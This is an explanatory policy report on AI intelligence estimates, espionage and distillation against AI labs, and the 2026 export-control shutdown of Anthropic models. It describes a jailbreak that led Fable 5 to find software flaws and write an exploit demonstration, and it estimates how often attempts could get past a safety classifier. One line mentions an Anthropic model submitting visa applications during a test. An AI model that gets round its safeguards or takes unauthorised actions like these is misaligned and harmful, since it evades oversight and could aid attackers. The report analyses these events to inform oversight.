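An intelligence estimate is an agency's written judgement of something uncertain. It starts with a precise question, such as "How many months after the best American model does a Chinese developer release one that scores as well on these tests?" The question "Is China catching up in AI?" is too vague, because two analysts could agree on every fact and give opposite answers.

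Analysts then collect evidence and judge each source. An intercepted message may reveal what an engineer told a manager, but the engineer may have exaggerated. An informant may want money. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows the buildings and cooling equipment but not which chips are inside. Companies usually publish the test scores that make them look good.

Analysts next compare explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses method to stop them from settling on a favourite and collecting support for it. They list every plausible explanation, then ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Evidence that fits all the explanations doesn't help analysts choose between them. They then pick the explanation with the least evidence against it.

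Vague wording about likelihood caused trouble in intelligence estimates for years. In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office had produced it, later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the current American standard for analysis, assigns percentage ranges to terms of likelihood.

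| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts also state their confidence, which reflects how good their evidence is, not how likely the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. If they know nothing about two football teams, they might also give either team a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, since one injury report could change their estimate to 80%. The directive forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It also requires analysis to be independent of politics.

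Other agencies then review the draft and can record a dissent. This catches mistakes, but it takes time and can lead to wording cautious enough for every agency to accept. Intelligence forecasts have generally been better than their reputation. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them quite accurate and, if anything, slightly underconfident. But most of those forecasts were about politics and security, and probably few involved a technology that changed every month.

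### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Public evidence on this question is unusually good, and it still points in different directions.

| Indicator | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of released models | The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months | Leaves out unreleased models in both countries |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 | The gap is wider than the developer's chosen benchmarks imply | Covers one model |
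| Size of data centres | One of China's largest sites has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest | Compares two sites and ignores how well companies use them |
| The DNI's annual threat assessment of 2025 | China almost certainly has a national strategy to overtake the United States in AI influence by 2030 | Describes an aim, not a present ability |

The data-centre figure comes from a November 2026 Epoch AI study that compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

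A rough calculation shows how badly the data-centre figure and the model index disagree. To grow from 7% to 100%, a site must double in capacity

log₂(1 / 0.07) ≈ 3.8 times.

Horinger is almost four years behind if the largest sites double in size every year, and almost two years behind if they double every six months. Either way, the hardware suggests a gap of years, while the released models suggest a gap of months. Comparing whole countries doesn't resolve this discrepancy, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, leaving less than 29% for all Chinese companies combined.

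CAISI's results are closer to the index than to the hardware, but they are hard to convert into months. In its September 2025 evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. A rival might take two months or a year to close a lead like that, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

Heuer's method of comparing competing hypotheses is useful for judging how far Chinese AI developers are behind American ones. They may be close behind through their own skill, close behind because they copy American models, or further behind than their released models suggest.

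| Evidence | Close through own skill | Close through copying | Further behind than it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released open-weight models trail by four months | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Chinese data centres are much smaller | Counts against, weakly | Fits | Fits |
| US agencies warn of large-scale copying | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
| DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests its developer had not featured | Counts against, weakly | Fits | Fits |
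| American staff use better models than the public can buy | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |

The four-month figure is the most quoted, but it doesn't help decide between the explanations because it fits all of them. Skill alone has the most evidence against it, but it is still possible because a shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to use each one well. Copying and a hidden American lead could both be real. The claim about copying comes from American agencies, and American companies also have an interest in it because it makes them look good and supports their case for protection.

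If Chinese developers are staying close by copying, American companies could widen the gap by blocking it. If they blocked it and the gap stayed the same, analysts would have good evidence that Chinese developers are keeping up through skill. Export controls on chips would make more difference if the hardware gap were about to start slowing Chinese research.

In the official style, an estimate from public evidence might read, "The best Chinese models are likely four to eight months behind the best released American models." "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Confidence would be moderate, because anyone can test the released models but their developers know the popular tests. Confidence would have to be low for unreleased models. Secret sources could help most with those, and an agency with a good informant in DeepSeek could do much better than Epoch AI.

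On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. A model four months behind one that handles 27-hour tasks would therefore manage tasks of about 12.5 hours, and a model eight months behind would manage about six. A president might make different decisions in those two cases, particularly about how long a safety review can last.

### The Soviet bomb estimate of September 1949

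The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September the CIA estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

The estimate was wrong by almost four years, and the bomb went off about ten months before even the earliest date the CIA had considered possible. The agency had given Truman the same two dates in July 1948 and had not changed either of them more than a year later.

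The error arose partly because American analysts paid close attention to how much uranium the Soviets could obtain, and underestimated it. They also did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviets still had to build reactors and factories, but they could copy a design they knew would work.

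Secrecy inside the American government made things worse. On 3 September an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and on 19 September a panel of scientists agreed that the dust came from a bomb. CIA analysts either did not have this information or did not use it in their estimate, which is dated the next day.

Chips could mislead analysts today as uranium did then. Judged by Horinger alone, China would be years from matching American models, but its released models are months behind. Theft could also close the gap much faster now. The Soviets needed four more years to make the bomb after Fuchs gave them a description of it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips.

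Estimates of AI progress are also easier to correct than estimates of the Soviet bomb program were. The Soviets kept their program secret, whereas DeepSeek and its rivals publish many of their models, and CAISI can test them the same week. If analysts say that Chinese models are six months behind and a new one turns out to be two months behind, they will quickly learn that they were wrong.

Unreleased models are harder to detect than the first Soviet bomb was. A nuclear explosion spreads dust that a plane can collect thousands of miles away, but a training run leaves no such trace. Satellite images can show that a data centre is using a lot of power, but a centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running existing models for customers. Abilities also grow from version to version, so no single moment corresponds to an explosion.

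Analysts can deal with the last problem by forecasting a specific event, such as when a Chinese open-weight model will first complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts, as Mythos did in April. The outcome would be clear, so officials could later check which forecasts were right. Analysts would also have to update their forecasts often, because a text that took agencies three months to agree on would be out of date before the president read it.

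### Protecting companies from spies

Frontier developers hold secrets worth billions of dollars, and many are young companies that hired thousands of people quickly. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting their models, research, and people", according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency had a reason to stress this. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to present itself as a protector while answering reports that it had pressed companies to pause cryptography research. But there is also independent evidence of the threat.

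On 13 October the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of bugging an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the alleged bug as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The board was made in China, as are many cheap electronics, so its origin is no evidence of who was listening. If the charge is true, it shows that an insider can get past a company's defences with very little money.

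Developers can also copy a model through its public service by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA warned in September that companies in China were doing this to American frontier models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, explains that the companies try to capture a model's reasoning as well as its outputs. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

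Distilling a model doesn't require breaking into a building or a server. A company can fight it by checking who its customers are and limiting suspicious accounts, and an intelligence agency can help identify who is behind those accounts. A thousand accounts in a dozen countries may look unrelated to OpenAI, but an agency that reads a foreign company's messages might learn that one team runs them all. Only OpenAI, however, can see what those accounts asked.

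The June memorandum gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA until 3 October to form security partnerships with companies. These could include sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises in which experts attack a model or network to find its weaknesses, help vetting staff, and protection for data centres. The government has long given defence contractors similar help. The NSA's December statement suggests that at least some of these partnerships exist, but it does not name the companies or describe the work.

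Vetting is the most delicate item on that list. Background checks might not have stopped someone like Fuchs, since Britain cleared him for secret work during the war. They would slow hiring in a field where many of the best researchers are foreign, and if a company rejected every Chinese-born applicant, the lost talent would far outweigh any gain in security. It would make more sense to vet only the people who can copy weights or access the most valuable training methods.

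Companies are also building their own defences. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Such hiring helps the company, but the agencies lose people they may not be able to spare. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

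A company may also hesitate to accept the NSA's help because staff who secure its servers could learn about its unreleased models, and the same agency decides which models count as covered. The NSA could reassure companies by publishing a rule that its security staff may not share what they learn with the people who make that decision, except in an emergency. The agency would lose some information, but more companies would accept its help.

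### The June memorandum and the Super Intelligence Force

Most of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 is about using AI rather than judging its dangers. It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024 that, among other things, had told the NSA's AI Security Center to develop quick classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The new memorandum gave the NSA and the DNI until early October to propose standard methods for testing AI in national security work, and it lets officials publish them "where appropriate". It also calls for an AI test range, more computing power and a reserve of outside experts. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

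The methods in the testing clause are meant to show whether an AI system is safe for the government to use. An intelligence agency needs to know whether a model will leak secrets or fail during an operation, which is a different question from whether the public version could help someone attack a hospital. Good test engineers could test for both, but the memorandum gives priority to the government's own needs.

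Civil liberties groups object to the memorandum for other reasons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to privacy and constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it. But such surveillance was already illegal, so these provisions add little unless someone outside the agencies checks compliance.

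Four months later, Trump put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy as well as intelligence about it. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, whose name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members.

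The task force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and decide what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. At that meeting it also commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists three subjects for that report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control and accountability of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

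The most practical part of the plan is a reporting system, which Michael is to build. Companies would use it to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A federal office with technical staff would be a much better place for such reports than California's emergency office.

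The leaders did not explain how they would punish a company that stayed silent, and no federal law requires these reports. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is focusing on existing law. Of its leaders, Ferguson has the clearest authority over companies, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That authority might cover a company that misled customers about a dangerous incident, but using it against one that only told the government late would be a stretch.

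Little about the task force's progress has become public since October. By 8 December it had used 54 of its 120 days.

Clayton's two roles conflict, because as DNI he is responsible for estimates that are supposed to be independent of politics, while as chairman of the task force he has to recommend a policy and defend it to the president. An analyst who thought that Chinese developers were two months behind, or that American safeguards were failing, might find it awkward to write that if Clayton had just told the White House something else. Asking the science advisers for the risk report avoids some of this problem, but they also work for the president and will depend on the NSA for classified test results. Clayton could protect his analysts by having the National Intelligence Council finish its own estimate before the task force reports, and by publishing as much of that estimate as secrecy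 allows.

### Britain's GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, has a less prominent part in overseeing AI. The AI Security Institute deals with developers, runs the tests and publishes results, while GCHQ contributes secret knowledge of threats. GCHQ's public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises businesses and writes unclassified assessments. In May 2025 the centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and the British tests of Mythos have since borne this out. When British analysts call something "likely", they mean a probability of 55% to 75%, a slightly narrower range than American analysts use.

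The British arrangement has a clear advantage. A company can give UK AISI a model without handing it directly to GCHQ, whose work includes breaking into computers, although the company can't be sure how much the two organisations share. GCHQ's experts can still help design realistic tests, and UK AISI can publish results that GCHQ would probably have kept secret.

A target's nationality matters less under British interception law than under American law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a judge must both approve a warrant to intercept a particular target's communications. In principle, a minister could seek a warrant against a British AI company, such as London-based Google DeepMind, if national security required it, though there is no public sign that any minister has.

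Most of the other leading developers are American, so GCHQ depends on its allies for information about them. The Five Eyes countries, which include Britain and the United States, jointly warned in June that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence. These countries have long avoided spying on one another, so if Washington stopped sharing what it learned about unreleased American models, GCHQ would have no easy way to find out for itself.

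## Restricting a model after a worrying finding

When officials learn that a model could help criminals or foreign spies, they have to decide how much of it to restrict, for whom and for how long. No American statute clearly lets them stop a company from offering a dangerous model to Americans, so they have relied on persuasion and on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two Anthropic models worldwide in a single evening.

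### What officials can do under US law

| Response | Legal basis | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | None needed | Hours | The company may ignore it |
| Release to selected customers first | The company's consent | Days to agree, weeks to complete | Sales come later, and officials influence who gets the model |
| Export letter to one company | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Same day | Can shut a model down for everyone, with no hearing beforehand |
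| Published export rule | The same Act | Usually weeks or months | Slow, though it treats every developer alike |
| Ban on government purchases | Procurement laws | Days | The government loses the model while the public keeps it |
| Ban on release | A new statute | Months or years | Could keep a useful model from everyone |

Private advice is enough when the company agrees that it has a problem. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, can help officials obtain information or goods, but it is hard to see how it would let them make a company withhold a model.

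The fastest compulsory option is an export letter, formally called an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department informs one company that it needs a licence to export a named item. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or consult the public before sending it. Wilfully breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives a letter will probably comply before contesting it.

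### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cyber defenders. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites an Axios source who said that Anthropic had completed pre-release testing with the government.

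Amazon's researchers then found that certain prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main partners. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Later that day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, told Amodei to expect a letter. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios reports that Amodei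 phoned Lutnick that night after realising what the letter meant, and that Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

That reply explains an otherwise strange order. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a rule based on nationality does little to contain it. The order worked only because Anthropic couldn't comply without a shutdown. A company that had already verified its customers' nationalities could have kept serving all Americans, including criminals.

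The order also affected research, because for two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff could not legally use the company's best released models without a licence. This is the strictest known American limit on a developer's internal use of AI, though it seems to have been a side effect, since the complaint was about a public product.

#### The government's reasons

The administration feared that hostile users would get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the company had not taken the request seriously and had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said that executives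 were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the first call gave no details of the flaw.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts can be true, because a company may be willing to fix a product but refuse to withdraw it within 90 minutes based on a phone call.

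Officials had some reason to act quickly. UK AISI had shown in April that an earlier Mythos could take over a simulated company network, and nobody in Washington could have known on the first afternoon how much Amazon's technique could do. A pause of a few days would have been easy to defend, but the shutdown lasted nearly three weeks, and the official's complaints about trust and manners don't justify that.

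#### Anthropic's reply

The same evening, Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a "narrow potential jailbreak". The company said that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a fair and open process set out in statute.

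Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper and said, "It's not a jailbreak." She thought the prompts drew out abilities that defenders need. Ma (2026), in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, notes that Anthropic showed Moussouris the paper, but her view is consistent with the open letter in which more than 100 security experts asked the administration to lift its restrictions.

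#### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. An American official told Axios that the company first tried to prove it had already solved the problem, then made more changes after CAISI and the NSA said its earlier ones were not good enough.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress" and cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). His letter covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It did not mention Fable 5, which stayed restricted for four more days even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This order makes some sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. The department withdrew the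 controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### What CAISI tested and what Anthropic promised

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. At exactly 99%, someone who tried 69 times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

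CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says that its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the account of the official who told Axios that CAISI had found Anthropic's changes inadequate. CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall but wanted one gap closed. Neither CAISI nor the NSA has published its results, so the public has only the company's flattering summary and an anonymous official's critical one. The same official said that the government had run its own tests of the jailbreak, but it hasn't published those results either.

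Anthropic also made several promises about future models:

- When a model makes a major advance in an area that matters to national security, government testers will get expanded early access to it and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working beside them.
- The company will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
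- It will watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

These would be valuable to CAISI, a poorly funded testing body that could use both the computing power and the engineers. But they are still promises, and Anthropic made them when it had just lost its best product and wanted it back. Anthropic itself asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5, even though the legal restriction had ended.

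### How serious was the jailbreak?

There was no agreed way to answer this in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, and is drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. The criteria give a mixed result when applied to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Evidence from June | Likely score |
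|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools allow | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Low |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Anthropic describes one borderline behaviour; Fox Business describes access to the model's full cyber abilities | Disputed |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try and takes little skill | Amazon got one exploit demonstration, but the number of attempts is not public | Unknown |
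| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | It was not public, but Amazon had it within three days of the release | Medium |

The low score for capability gain is Anthropic's best argument, and it rests on Anthropic's own tests. Those tests show that Amazon's results were unremarkable, but they don't show the most that the technique could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. To check that, a tester would have to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do, such as a long attack on a simulated network, and no such results are public.

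Even the basic facts are in dispute. Fox Business reported that five other companies testing the release had also found a way around the safeguards, which would raise the discoverability score. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, but the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites public reports that the method could reveal previously unknown flaws.

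My reading of "borderline" in Anthropic's account depends on how it sets its classifiers.

 

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still gets nothing dangerous. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within the margin. If so, officials who react to every bypass will punish cautious companies, because a developer that blocks less has fewer safeguards to get around. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and Anthropic said in June that other public models could find them without a bypass.

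The proposal also lacks a rule for combining the four scores, and the choice of rule could decide the result. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 10. One jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain and 10 for everything else, while another scores 6 throughout. Averaging ranks the first as worse, at 7.5 against 6. Multiplying ranks the second as worse, at 1,296 against 0. Multiplication makes more sense, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless however easy it is to use.

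The companies drafting the standard would also be assessed under it. Anthropic wants low scores for its models, and Amazon invests in Anthropic and reported the flaw. A neutral assessor would need Amazon's exact prompts and a record of its failed attempts, access to Fable 5 with the old and new safeguards, and the settings Anthropic used for the weaker models. It would also need harder tasks to try, and a scoring rule that someone else had set beforehand. CAISI could do this work if the administration let it publish the results.

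### Is using a model online an export?

The Commerce Department's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

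Mayer Brown calls the department's approach new in two ways. Earlier AI controls covered a model's weights, but this letter seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

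The policy argument for the change is strong. A foreign spy looking for flaws in American software needs only the model's answers, so export law makes little sense if it blocks downloads of the weights but allows unlimited use online. The legal argument is weaker. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters don't think the department already has it. The regulation on military intelligence is also a poor fit for an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

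A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that builds software for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the directive went beyond the export act and asked the judge to cancel the directive.

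The government withdrew the controls a week later, and there seems to be no public report of a ruling since. The case may now be moot, meaning the judge has nothing left to decide. Legion could argue that it isn't, because the department might do the same again. But the export act also exempts most of these decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so Legion would probably have to show that the department had acted outside its powers altogether. Until a court rules or Congress acts, the department can send another company the same kind of letter.

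Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under President George W. Bush, criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the episode. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also quotes his complaint that the same bureau has a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China. In posts on X that Ma quoted, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warned that developers might respond by keeping more models in-house and telling the government less. That would leave officials worse off, because they depend on companies to report problems.

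A statute could let officials act as quickly as they did with the June letter while avoiding most of the letter's faults. It could let them pause a model for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, but require written findings and a judge's approval for anything longer. Where possible, the pause should apply only to the dangerous function. For example, Anthropic could have blocked all cybersecurity requests and left Fable 5 available for everything else.

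### GPT-5.6 and release by request

The administration also intervened with OpenAI, but less forcefully. The two had been discussing GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown, and in late June officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

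On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. The company said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July, so the restricted stage lasted about twelve days.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
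| Stated reason | A reported jailbreak | Security review; no specific flaw made public |
| Legal instrument | Export letter | Request |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Effect | No access for anyone for nearly three weeks | Approved partners only for about twelve days |

A staged release is much less disruptive than a recall. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 by 26 June, whereas Legion had built on Fable 5. Cyber defenders can also use the model while testers look for faults. But the request to OpenAI rested on weaker evidence, which is a problem. Officials never publicly identified anything wrong with GPT-5.6. Because they asked instead of ordering, there was also no decision for them to explain or for OpenAI to challenge.

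David Sacks objected that the administration was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. Choosing early customers lets officials grant commercial favours.

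### The Department of War and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had fought the government over how the military could use its models. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it thought Claude was too unreliable.

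The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that the country couldn't do without it.

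Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official now building the Super Intelligence Force's system for reporting AI incidents. Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during military operations. Yet the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

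Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Anthropic had shown that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government had largely abandoned its claim about a backdoor. The government was left with a lack of "trust" in the company, based on the company's public criticism. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the law Hegseth cited, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, did not cover Anthropic and did not allow him to order contractors to boycott it.

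Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk* identifies as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Challenges to that designation go to a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington. A divided panel ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, holding that the secretary's job included weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

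As Judge Lin said, the military can refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. The dispute still matters for how governments restrict dangerous models, because it shows how easily a security power can be used to punish a critic. In June an official again cited a lack of trust in Anthropic when explaining the export letter. There is no good evidence that the letter was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a real reason to worry. But the government would have been much easier to believe if it had published its test results.

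### The report of secret rejections

VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". If he means models other than the ones already described, the government has been restricting AI in secret for months. The claim is one sentence in his article, and no other report has confirmed it.

VandeHei may partly be describing events that were already public. The government pulled back two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and delayed a third, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra could look like a government rejection from the outside, although OpenAI said the model had failed the company's own safety standard. But he also describes the NSA slowing unreleased models, which suggests he has other cases in mind.

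The government could reject a model in secret. The Commerce Department can send an export letter without publishing it, and after June a private request might be enough. A company would have little reason to reveal that the government thought its next model too dangerous to sell, particularly if it hoped for approval a month later. A rejection could still come to light, because publicly traded companies have to disclose events that matter to investors, and losing a flagship model would probably count.

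VandeHei calls the government's handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking", and it may have been. But if officials did reject several models, outsiders can't tell whether they stopped serious dangers or repeated the mistakes of June with less publicity. Officials could publish the number of models they have restricted, and the legal basis and duration of each restriction, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

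## Restricting research findings: the case of cryptography

The government could take Fable 5 off the market in an evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but it has no similar way to withdraw a scientific finding. After Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption, officials had to decide who could know about them and whether anyone should look for more.

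### Why a finding is harder to restrict than a product

A mathematical finding may fit on a few pages, so an employee can photograph it, or remember it and change jobs, and the company may never learn that anyone has a copy.

Other people can also make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that the agency kept secret. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method four years later, and their version, RSA, became one of the most widely used. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published the technique 16 years later, in 1990. AI will probably shorten these gaps, because anyone with an equally good model can give it the same problem.

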